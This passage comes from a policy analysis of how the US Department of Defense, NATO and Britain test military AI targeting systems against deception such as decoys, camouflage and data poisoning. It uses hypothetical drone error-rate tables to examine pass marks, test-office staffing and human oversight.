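The manual's firmest rule on deception covers live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. These tests "must" include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, extraction and other techniques against AI. The manual is less strict about tests of the model by itself, which "may" include tracking its performance "in the presence of adversarial attacks".

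The manual's definitions vary in quality. Evasion covers any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system into inaccurate results, so it includes both hiding a truck and making a bus look like one. Data poisoning includes corrupting test data, which is sensible because an enemy who does this can help a bad model pass. Interrogation means querying a system for information, which an enemy could do with a captured drone to find out which patterns fool it. But the manual defines extraction as retrieving information from data "using AI techniques", which describes an ordinary use of AI rather than an attack, so testers have to work out for themselves what to try.

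Several other rules would make a test hard to game. Testers keep an independent set of data that developers never see, which must include both familiar examples and examples unlike the training data. If testers put striped trucks in that set, a developer cannot prepare for those particular pictures. The programme manager must also give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and test organisations help write contracts that secure access to the trained model. With that access, testers could mount the kind of full-knowledge attack that Woo and Lee used against their car detector.

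A hidden set of pictures is a fixed list, so it cannot replace a search for new patterns. The manual does not specify how long the mock attackers should search, what they may know or how many trials they should run. Each test agency decides what counts as an adequate test, and the manual's example criteria are how varied the data are and how closely they match the place where the system will be used.

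The department has supplemented the manual with guidebooks for developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) appeared in February, and in September the department finished a companion for autonomous systems that includes a section on Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, 2025). According to a slide from CSIAC (2025), a military information centre for cybersecurity and software, instructions and manuals set out "WHAT is required", and guidebooks give practitioners detail on "HOW" to do it. A guidebook can therefore recommend a good way to attack a classifier, but a binding pass mark would belong in a manual or in a weapon's own requirements.

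Part of the difficulty is technical. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page of the Department of Defense's developmental testing office, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". The department's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has worked on both. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) produced a shared testbed called Armory, on which researchers can run the same attacks against different defences, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches. A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a team that attacks military AI under operational conditions. Researchers can use this work to determine how to test AI, but policymakers and commanders have to decide how many wrong engagements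 are too many.

### Which errors the tests count

The manual requires each programme's test strategy to include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of objects labelled as targets that really are targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the model finds.

These measures can give conflicting results. One example is the earlier hypothetical road with 100 enemy trucks and 900 civilian vehicles, assuming the drone attacks everything it labels a truck.

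| Setting | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95.9% | 98.4% | 60% | 1 |
| Looser | 98.1% | 90.9% | 90% | 9 |
| Strict, after the enemy paints stripes | 91.9% | 95.2% | 20% | 1 |

The looser setting scores higher on accuracy even though it leads to attacks on nine times as many civilian vehicles, because a missed truck lowers accuracy as much as a wrongly attacked car. The stripes lower all three scores for the strict setting without putting anyone else in danger. If 97 per cent accuracy were required, the strict setting would fail and the looser one would pass.

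Precision is closer to what matters for civilians, but it depends on how many civilian vehicles are on the road. If the road carried 9,000 of them instead of 900, the same weapon on the looser setting would attack 90 at the same error rate, and its precision would fall to 50 per cent. A useful requirement would therefore have to limit both the share of civilian vehicles that the weapon attacks under a stated deception and the total number of such attacks that commanders will accept on a mission.

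The manual lets programmes add such measures, and one item on its list is close to one. Testers evaluate how often a system "performed unintended tasks", which for a weapon could include unintended engagements. This item is part of the evaluation of how people and machines work together, and the manual sets no limit for it.

### Whether the operator notices

The directive assumes, without giving evidence, that a person would notice the machine's error. The same part of the manual requires tests of this assumption, which makes human supervision measurable. Operational testers must evaluate whether users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves its expected limits, and whether they can "recognize and react to unexpected" behaviour in time to prevent unintended outcomes.

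The result will depend on whether the testers deceive the machine while the operator is watching. Suppose a decoy causes the weapon to select a wrong object in 10 of 100 attempts. Operators with their own view of the scene might stop 8 of the 10, leaving 2 wrong engagements. Operators who see only the deceived system's output might stop 2, leaving 8. A tester who measured the operators' performance on ordinary malfunctions, such as a frozen display, could easily report 2 wrong engagements for a weapon that would make 8 when deceived.

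The manual requires testers to attack AI during live-fire testing, and it assigns the evaluation of users to operational testing. Testers may combine the two, and the manual encourages integrated tests, but it does not explicitly require a trial in which an operator supervises a weapon under adversarial attack. Such a trial would be the most informative one for the argument that deception is a reason to keep human control.

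### Staff and access at the test office

People also have to apply the standards. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The services' own agencies carry out most operational tests, while the office approves plans and evaluates results for the programmes on its oversight list.

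On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the cuts to an internal review, which found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported a claimed saving of $300 million a year. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* agreed that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned that the department might lose independent oversight.

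The size of the cut depends on whether one counts existing staff or authorised posts. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order, which allowed 30 civilians and 15 military staff. That is a cut of 63 per cent in civilians and 52 per cent overall. GAO counted authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, or by 76 per cent, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). Vacant posts probably explain most of the difference.

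The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173, but there are now almost six programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from about two. This ratio is rough because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military officers. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published on 30 June, attributes the shorter list to several factors, so staff cuts may not explain all of it.

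GAO concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the officers who follow individual programmes told the auditors that they had been assigned more programmes, or programmes in areas they did not know well. The order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the department's test data, and officers could not access the central data for about two months. GAO saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

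The letter comes from members of the armed services committees who want the cuts reversed and who chose GAO findings that support their case. Neither document identifies an autonomous weapon that missed a test because of the cuts. But adversarial testing is unusually demanding. For example, to support a limit of 1 wrong engagement in 100 for each of four kinds of deception, a programme would need 299 error-free trials per kind, or 1,196 for one version of the model. A drone whose model was retrained every month would need 14,352 trials a year. Only automated testing and simulation could come near that figure, and the manual requires testers to automate as much as possible. Someone still has to check the simulation against reality, since Woo and Lee's simulation identified the wrong patch as the greater threat.

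GAO is most concerned about middle-tier programmes, a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding. As of February 2026, the central test office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. GAO heard concerns that the services might be using this route and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing on every route, whether or not the office oversees the programme, but no central office checks that the services meet this requirement for unlisted programmes.

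Outsiders have also lost a source of evidence. According to the letter, the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. The signatories argue that the law requires an unclassified version whenever the office classifies a report. They also complain that the department had carried out none of the 13 recommendations from a December 2025 GAO audit, which found that test policies often failed to bring in testers early.

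### Pressure to field faster

The department made other changes in 2026 to get uncrewed weapons to troops faster. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems. On 5 November he issued a revised memorandum on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes an order to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a task force.

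Delay is risky, because drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. But under that rule, an official who wants another month of tests against decoys now has to put a risk on record, while an official who approves the weapon does not. The memorandum covers counter-drone weapons whether or not they are autonomous. Some of them are likely to be supervised defensive systems that are exempt from the directive's senior reviews, so earlier tests are an especially important safeguard for them.

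Autonomous Warfare Command, the new headquarters that Hegseth proposed on 30 September, may have a larger effect. Vincent reports that a memorandum of 30 November sets a target of initial capability by 1 October 2027 and tasks the command with working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems. Its planners intend to consult Congress by the end of 2026 about giving the command powers like those of an armed service to buy equipment. The milestones Vincent lists cover careers, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

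Those powers would fit awkwardly into Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, the armed services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, the only combatant command among them, must design robust weapons and test them. Other combatant commanders have duties about how weapons are used, such as using them in a manner consistent with their testing. If Autonomous Warfare Command starts to develop weapons, the general rule that all autonomous weapons undergo realistic tests will still apply, as will the 2024 manual, which binds the head of every component. But the paragraph on resilience to "adversarial attacks and spoofing" will not name the command unless the Department of Defense amends it.

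### Separate and secret thresholds

A single published pass mark for every weapon would be too lax for some and impossible for others to meet, which is why programmes tailor their metrics under the manual. The acceptable error rate depends on how often a weapon meets friendly forces, as the Patriot figures illustrate, and on its warhead, who else is nearby and what happens if it does not fire.

Another reason for secrecy is that publishing the test requirements would help an enemy deceive the systems. If the department announced that its drones must recognise a truck with up to 30 per cent of its surface covered by a pattern, the enemy would cover 40 per cent. A published list of tested deceptions would also show the enemy which ones the testers left out.

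Both arguments are sound, but neither justifies having no threshold. A secret limit can still be testable if the programme fixes it before the trials and someone other than the developer checks the result. The department could also publish the procedure and keep the values classified. An enemy would learn very little, for example, from a rule requiring every programme to set a maximum rate of wrong engagements under attack, show with 95 per cent confidence that the system stays within it, and report any waiver to Congress.

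Secret thresholds depend heavily on independent checkers because journalists, academics and allied governments cannot examine them. This makes the reduced test office a weak point. GAO found that the reorganisation had made it harder for the office's staff to work in secure facilities, and suggested that Congress consider providing more secure workspace. It also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes.

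### What a weapon could fail

The manual goes further than the directive on interference by requiring live-fire tests to include evasion and data poisoning attacks. It does not specify which patterns or false signals to use, or how strong they should be. It also names measures, though a weapon can score higher on one of them, accuracy, while attacking more civilians. Each programme's requirements set the required level. A US weapon can therefore fail a robustness test if its programme has written down a limit, but outsiders will usually not see the failure.

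The manual only partly specifies the test itself. It requires hidden data, access to the developer's training data and realistic conditions, but leaves the number of trials and the strength of the attacker to the test plan. Its rules for what happens after fielding are better. Programmes must decide in advance which developments will trigger new tests, and must plan to re-evaluate their metrics as threats change. A programme could make the first sighting of striped trucks a trigger. This would partly close a gap in the directive, under which a new enemy countermeasure does not by itself reopen an approval.

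Test agencies evaluate a weapon and report on it. The manual does not specify a result that blocks fielding, though the senior reviewers can refuse a weapon after a bad report. The test director can also approve exceptions to the manual for programmes on the oversight list. If a weapon is exempt from senior review and not on the oversight list, the service that wants it may write the requirement, run the test and judge the result.

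## NATO's principles of reliability and governability

The limits a US programme sets for its weapons do not bind other countries. But NATO's 32 members plan to fight together and exchange data on targets, so an enemy who deceives one member's sensors may also mislead another member's commanders. On 21 October 2021, NATO defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy, which set common principles for military AI (NATO, 2021). Only a summary of the strategy is public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian research group, pointed out.

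### Where the enemy appears in the strategy

In the summary, NATO lists six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to all types of military AI. Reliability and governability are the most relevant to deception, and both closely resemble their counterparts in the US ethical principles of 2020.

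Under NATO's reliability principle, AI applications "will have explicit, well-defined use cases". Their safety, security, and robustness must undergo "testing and assurance within those use cases across their entire life cycle", which can include "established NATO and/or national certification procedures".

Under the principle of governability, allies will develop and use AI applications "according to their intended functions". The applications must allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and provide "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". They must also allow for steps such as disengaging or deactivating systems that "demonstrate unintended behaviour".

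A separate passage, "Minimising Interference in Allied AI", predicts that hostile states and other actors will probably try to exploit defects or limitations in allied AI. Allies and NATO "must strive to protect" their AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage", "in line with the Reliability Principle". They "should" also develop security certification requirements, such as security audits for "stress-testing" and methods for analysing threats. The passage does not mention governability or human control.

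NATO therefore accepts Scharre's first premise, that an enemy can fool the machine, but treats it mainly as a reason for allies to test, harden and certify the machine. The strategy requires human responsibility for a different reason. Under "Responsibility and Accountability", "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability". On this reasoning, an ally that discovers a new way to deceive its drones has reason to retest them, but no new reason to put a person in charge of each attack.

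The principles can also be read together. Governability covers unintended behaviour whatever its cause, including when a false signal sends a drone towards a bus. Testing would then deal with the deceptions that testers thought of, and the power to disengage would deal with the ones they missed. This is a sensible reading, and it would make deception a reason for human control. But the summary does not make this connection, and its wording, like that of the US principle, would allow an automatic cut-off instead of a human decision.

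NATO's policy on autonomous systems also treats deception separately from responsible use. Defence ministers endorsed the Autonomy Implementation Plan in October 2022. In the plan's public summary, NATO applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI, and calls on allies to protect against "interference and deception in our systems". That call is in a section called "Protecting our edge", alongside efforts to stop rivals from acquiring allied technology. The section on responsible use does not mention deception.

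Some research done with NATO supports treating interference as a matter of protection. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council foresight study carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, examines how an enemy could attack data, algorithms and computing power by cyber, kinetic and electromagnetic means. It concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, although the consequences differ once forces depend on AI. This conclusion fits hacking and poisoned data better than physical disguises such as painted trucks. The study also warns that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for human error, so the person meant to catch a deception may find the job harder than before.

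### The Review Board and its certification standard

To put the principles into practice, NATO announced a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. The board's first task would be to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard for responsible AI. Each member country nominates one person to the board, who may come from government, universities, industry or civil society.

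The Board has limited authority under its founding summary (NATO, 2022). NATO's own bodies must comply with the certification standard "once issued", and their project leaders periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, but Allies "may choose" to use the Board's toolkits. Member countries own nearly all the weapons that NATO would use in a war, so the binding requirements cover few of the systems that could attack the wrong target. The Board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

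NATO describes the certification standard as a "process standard", which prescribes steps rather than results. It could, for example, require a developer to attack a drone's classifier with printed patterns and record what happened. Even if the patterns fooled the drone every time, the developer would have met the standard unless it also defined a failing result. NATO promised that the standard would include quality controls, which could define one.

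The Board began work on 7 February 2023 to translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably for governability, traceability and reliability, and NATO (2023) expected it to finish by the end of that year. In late November, a senior NATO official quoted in C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023) still expected to meet that deadline. Six months later, in a presentation from NATO headquarters, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Nguyen (2024) listed standards, assessments and toolkits among the Board's tasks but mentioned no finished standard. Nguyen also warned that technology was outpacing the development of rules.

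NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), a web page updated on 8 July, still lists the Board. Its timeline records the start of work on the standard, but not its completion or the release of a toolkit. NATO may have finished either for internal use. But without a public text, a manufacturer cannot design a weapon to meet the standard, and outsiders cannot find out whether it includes an adversarial test.

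Allies that want a ready-made checklist may get one from the United States instead. In the last months of the Biden administration, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reported that the Pentagon was preparing versions of its online toolkit for other users, including foreign allies.

### More testing, but less about the enemy

NATO (2024) released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) called its treatment of testing "much more detailed and directive" than the brief suggestions of 2021. That description fits the plans for testing institutions. In the public summary, NATO calls for an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing and evaluation, built on the test centres of its technology accelerator, DIANA. DIANA had 182 test centres in 28 countries by March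 2024. Test sites must be able to determine whether allies can use an AI application safely and in line with the principles. NATO will also recommend best practices for testing and certification.

The revised summary covers deception in less detail than the old one. It has a heading on "minimising adversarial interference", but the paragraphs below it concern international norms, disinformation and strategic foresight. It omits the 2021 commitments to threat analysis and stress-testing. It mentions tests under a variety of "technological, procedural and operational conditions", which could include a hostile team's attempts to fool the model, but it does not require such attempts.

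NATO's later policies emphasize speed more. Under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which leaders endorsed in June 2025, allies aim to bring new products into service within 24 months. The plan gives them shared objectives and best practices to "accept risk" and promises "NATO standards of approval that build trust". NATO's public outline does not specify what a product must withstand to be approved.

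The most concrete progress has been on test ranges. NATO (2026) reported that a range in Latvia, where electronic warfare equipment can be tested in the open, held its first campaign for drones and counter-drone systems from 9 to 13 March. Allison, in *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality*, reports that a political decision exempted the range from the standard restrictions on airspace and electronic warfare tests, so companies can arrange a trial within days, compared with months in some other European countries. An ally without such a range would struggle to certify a weapon against live jamming. Tests of painted or printed patterns need no such exemption, so the restrictions do not explain why NATO has no published test for them.

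| Policy or programme | Public text | Effect on allies | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, 2021 | Summary | Political commitment to six principles | Allies "should" develop stress-testing |
| Autonomy Implementation Plan, 2022 | Summary | Political commitment | None in the summary |
| Certification standard and toolkits, begun in 2023 | None announced | Voluntary, though the standard will bind NATO bodies | Unknown |
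| Revised AI strategy, 2024 | Summary | Political commitment | None in the summary |
| Rapid Adoption Action Plan, 2025 | Outline | Shared objectives and best practices | None in the outline |
| Latvian test campaigns, 2026 | Announcements | A service that allies can use | Electronic warfare trials, with no published pass mark |

### Why certification stays with the members

NATO has practical reasons for leaving certification to its members. Countries buy and own the weapons and remain legally responsible for how their forces use them. The 2021 principles do not override national obligations, and NATO presents them as a "baseline" because some allies already had principles of their own. Britain and France, for example, have national rules. NATO also decides by consensus, so a binding limit on wrong engagements would need the consent of every ally, including any whose drones would fail it.

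Secrecy is a further obstacle. The US test manual gives American testers access to a model and its training data, but a government may be reluctant to share these with the 31 other NATO members because a leak would help an enemy deceive the weapon.

National certificates cause few difficulties while each country uses its own weapons on its own data, but NATO is moving away from that arrangement. Seawaves (2025) reprinted an announcement of the alliance's first Data Strategy, under which allies will share data and machine-learning models by common standards while each keeps control of its own data. *NATO reaffirms alliance unity, collective defense in Ankara declaration* (Donmez, 2026) reports that leaders also pledged in July 2026 to develop a shared "warfighting cloud". Once allies share data, an enemy that corrupts one country's images could also damage models that other countries train.

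NATO may next use AI in targeting. UA.News' *NATO tests layered drone defense in Latvia*, which relays a Jerusalem Post report, describes trials of the Next Generation Targeting programme in October 2026. The programme would use AI to help combine national data and would cut the time between receiving information and making a decision by more than half. A human must still make the final decision to use force. This rule is firmer than anything in the 2021 principles, but the person would decide faster and rely partly on data from other countries' sensors.

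In a hypothetical network of this kind, Ally A has certified that its classifier mistakes at most 1 decoy in 100 for a truck, while Ally B tolerates 10 in 100. Each classifier finds 90 per cent of real trucks. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the network's error rates depend on how it combines their reports, and it may mistake more decoys for trucks than Ally A's certificate allows.

| The network reports a target if | Decoys reported, per 1,000 | Real trucks found, per 1,000 |
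|---|---|---|
| A identifies a truck | 10 | 900 |
| B identifies a truck | 100 | 900 |
| Either identifies a truck | 109 | 990 |
| Both identify a truck | 1 | 810 |

If the network accepts a report from either ally, A's commanders face almost eleven times as many false targets as A's certificate allows. If it requires both allies to agree, the commanders face far fewer, but the network misses more trucks. The figure of 1 in 1,000 also assumes that the two classifiers make errors independently. If every decoy that fools A's classifier also fools B's, perhaps because both countries trained on the same shared images, the network will report 10 in 1,000.

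Ally A could refuse ally B's data, test B's classifier itself, or accept the data on trust. Refusal weakens the common defence, and testing takes time and access. The allies cannot even compare certificates if A counts decoys mistaken for real targets and B measures overall accuracy.

### Whether common principles are worth having

NATO intends its common principles to provide "coherence" so that allied forces can work together more easily. The commander of a multinational force can expect each contributed system to have a defined use and some means of deactivation, even if the details differ. Governments without their own AI policy have a starting point, and test centres in different countries can organise their work around the same six principles. Joint trials can then reveal problems that separate national tests would miss. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which leads the alliance's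 military modernisation, described a trial in which participants from 21 countries combined more than 215 radars, detectors, jammers and other systems into a single counter-drone force rather than testing each one alone.

The case against the principles is that nobody can enforce them. The Board relies on self-assessment within NATO and voluntary adoption outside it, and there is no public procedure for dealing with an ally that fields a weapon without testing it against deception. Two countries can both describe their drones as reliable after doing very different amounts of work. The shared word may then even do harm, by leading commanders to trust data they would otherwise have checked. Allied commanders evidently do not regard the matter as settled. The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier, the head of Allied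 Command Transformation, telling a conference in November 2026 that trust in data sharing, AI agents and decision-making tools "is the most important thing".

The objection about enforcement is currently correct, but NATO could address it by controlling access. It cannot forbid a country to own a poorly tested drone, but allies could agree that only systems that pass a common test may feed data into a shared targeting network. Procurement offers similar leverage. NATO's Drone Edge initiative, which leaders announced in July 2026, will spend more than $40 billion on counter-drone capabilities over five years and includes a marketplace for systems that are "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible". A manufacturer excluded from that marketplace would lose sales. If the tests cover decoys and spoofing as well as compatibility, the label could improve robustness more than the principles have.

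For now, NATO's public documents leave most of the five questions open. They describe interference only in general terms, as manipulation, sabotage or deception, and do not specifically mention evasion, data poisoning or false navigation signals. They set no measure of failure and no threshold that a weapon must meet. They require testing within a system's defined uses and throughout its life, but do not specify the number of trials or the strength of the mock attacker. NATO or national authorities may certify the result. The principles require that a system can be switched off if it misbehaves in use, but they set no consequence for failing a test beforehand, so any consequence depends on the owner's national rules.

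## British, French and Australian guidance

NATO leaves the consequences of a failed test to national rules. Britain has detailed rules on how defence staff must test, approve and withdraw AI. France renounces one class of autonomous weapon and accepts another. In Australia, which is not a NATO member, government defence scientists have proposed a checklist and a way of recording risks.

These documents contain two kinds of duty. A process duty requires a person to do something, such as assess a risk, record it or decide whether to accept it. A performance duty requires the weapon to reach a set level of performance, such as no more than 1 wrong engagement in 100 trials. As with NATO's planned process standard, a team can fulfil every process duty and still field a weapon that an enemy can easily fool.

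### Human involvement in the 2022 British policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operational parameters beforehand. The ministry says, for example, that a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react.

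The ministry bases its requirement for human involvement on law, ethics and responsibility. It argues that weapons without such involvement could not satisfy the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law or Britain's own values. Its list of six challenges in adopting AI includes unpredictability in "new or complex environments", but the ministry treats this as a property of AI systems and does not mention that an enemy might provoke it.

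The policy addresses enemy interference only indirectly, under a separate principle that AI must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". To explain why AI must be secure, the ministry cites "the challenges of the information environment" and calls for cybersecurity, data protection and privacy. These measures do not cover physical deception, such as hiding a truck under a camouflage net. The policy does not give deception as a reason for human involvement and barely gives it as a reason for robustness.

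### Reports that Britain might let AI choose targets

On 1 June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets. A Greek account of the same report, in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), quotes the armed forces minister, Al Carns, as saying he wanted to be able to take the person out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. He added that his view did not contradict official policy.

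Carns may be right, depending on what he meant. Under the 2022 policy, setting a weapon's parameters can be enough human involvement, so a person need not choose each target. A commander could send a drone to attack trucks in a given area for an hour, let it choose among them, and still comply. A weapon with no meaningful human involvement at any stage would not comply. Carns's phrase could cover either case. The two reports describe a debate within government rather than a decision.

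Scharre wanted to keep people in control because an enemy can deceive the machine, but others cite the enemy as a reason against human control. Semafor quotes an official who said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", presumably because a side that waits for approval acts more slowly. Both concerns can be valid, but acting faster is of little use if the weapon attacks decoys.

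Britain is buying more AI for targeting. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reported that 26 companies had won places on contracts for Asgard, a programme to help British land forces find and strike targets faster. The Ministry of Defence still maintained that it did not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon.

### What JSP 936 requires

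The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns the 2022 principles into duties for ministry staff who develop or use AI. It uses "must" for compulsory duties and "should" for recommended ones.

JSP 936 deals with deception much more directly than the policy does. It requires security analyses to consider how an adversary could cause "an incorrect output due to a misleading input". This describes evasion, which includes the use of camouflage nets and painted stripes. The analyses must also cover the security of training data, since poisoned data can make a system unsafe in use.

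The ministry defines robustness as the ability of AI to respond appropriately to inputs outside its intended design. This is broader than the American principle of reliability, which limits testing to defined uses. Teams must demonstrate safe behaviour outside the "operational design domain", the conditions developers designed the AI for. They must also define and demonstrate a suitable response to unusual inputs they can reasonably expect. For example, a drone might decline to attack any vehicle it cannot identify.

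The rules on data have become more important since August 2026. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an agreement of 24 August that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Such data can include real camouflage that British testers would not have thought of. But Russian forces partly control what Ukrainian cameras record, and they could stage scenes that would mislead models trained on the footage. JSP 936 requires staff to assure the origin of all training and test data, partly to keep out vulnerabilities that an adversary has introduced. Cole and Wilkinson want the government to invest in further guardrails, including mandatory testing.

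JSP 936 also requires "meaningful human control", which it justifies on grounds of human responsibility and accountability. It links people to deception only loosely, by requiring teams to analyse how people help keep the system resilient and advising that an expert check AI output that supports risky decisions. In the passage on security, however, the ministry suggests that a system may need to defend and monitor itself "with minimal manual interference". That passage is about protecting the system, not choosing targets, but it shows that the ministry does not regard a person as the general remedy for interference with a system.

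Several provisions soften these duties. The cover note describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. If the nature of the AI makes a requirement impossible to meet, a team can adapt the requirement after assessing the extra risk. The ministry also promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

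Only some of the more detailed guidance is public. The toolkit for assessing ethical risk, in a second part of JSP 936, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, part of the AI Knowledge Tree. The Tree is a discussion tool for ministry project teams, created with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). One of its cards, *Principles into Practice*, calls regular testing under adversarial scenarios "essential to maintain robustness over time". Another card, on security, accepts that absolute security may be impossible and aims for an "acceptable level" of risk. Neither card gives a figure. Dstl has also published a guide to assurance, the work of building justified confidence in a system. A summary of the guide, *Ensuring the Safety of AI*, warns against fielding a system while it is still unsafe and against fielding it too late.

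### A camouflaged truck in the British process

A hypothetical drone programme illustrates how these duties work together. The programme requires the drone's target-recognition model to find 90 per cent of enemy trucks, and testers show the model 1,000 of them.

| Trucks in the test | Number shown | Number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 960 | 912 | 95% |
| Under camouflage nets | 40 | 8 | 20% |
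| All | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

The model passes, although it misses four out of five camouflaged trucks. If the enemy put half its trucks under nets, the share found would fall to 57.5 per cent.

The project team is the first party responsible for finding this fault. JSP 936 requires tests across the operational design domain, including its boundaries and "realistic edge cases", and it calls for a separate team to verify the model with separate data. The project team must also demonstrate a suitable response to unusual inputs that it can reasonably expect. Camouflage nets are among the easiest enemy measures to expect, so the team cannot avoid the problem by leaving camouflage out of the domain. But JSP 936 does not fix the number of camouflaged trucks in the test or require a separate score for them. It recommends only that teams consider whether rare classes need extra examples.

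If nobody notices the fault before fielding, the required monitoring in use may not reveal it either. The drone's own records do not show a truck it overlooked, and somebody has to count the wrecks of vehicles it wrongly attacked. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, a programme cannot check whether wrong engagements in war stay within its limit.

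Once the team knows about the fault, it must include the fault in the description of known errors and weaknesses that accompanies the model. It must also tell the risk owner about any vulnerability that remains. If the fault creates a safety risk, the team must analyse it in the wider safety case too.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the drone, the main claim might rest on three others: that the model rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for targets, that the commander restricts the search area, and that an operator can stop an attack. The team has to support each claim with test results, procedures or user trials.

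Missing an enemy truck does not contradict any of the three claims, but fixing that fault may create a safety problem. Suppose the developers retrain the model on pictures of netting, and it now finds 32 of the 40 camouflaged trucks. Its overall score rises to 94.4 per cent. But it has also learned to associate draped cloth with military vehicles, and it labels 15 of 500 civilian lorries under tarpaulins as targets, up from 1. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, so the team could discover this, but only if the tests include tarpaulins. The first claim in the safety case would then need new evidence or a stricter limit on where the drone may fly.

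### Who accepts the risk

The risk owner must judge whether the evidence justifies how much users will rely on the AI. The level of approval depends on an ethical risk rating, which combines impact and likelihood.

| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | One of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-level body, such as the committee that approves investments |
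| Severe or critical | The ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |

Each budget-holding organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When the drone passes from its developers to its users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. The UK Ministry of Defence still called JSP 936 its principal framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI when it described *Laying the Groundwork*, its 2025 report on these officers.

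The rating counts only the residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". It can therefore depend on what the team assumes about human control. Suppose the drone's operator is one of the safeguards, and the team assumes that operators would stop 14 of the 15 attacks on civilian lorries. The residual risk is then 1 attack per 500 lorries, the same as before the retraining, and the rating need not change. But if operators see only the drone's own label and stop 3 of the 15 attacks, the true figure is 12 per 500 lorries.

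Assuming that a person will notice the error can therefore lower the rating and allow someone less senior to approve the weapon. JSP 936 requires users to take part in testing and calls for training on unusual cases that put people and machines under stress. Like the US test manual, it does not expressly require testing whether operators notice when an enemy has deceived the AI. Such testing should come before anyone counts the operator as a safeguard.

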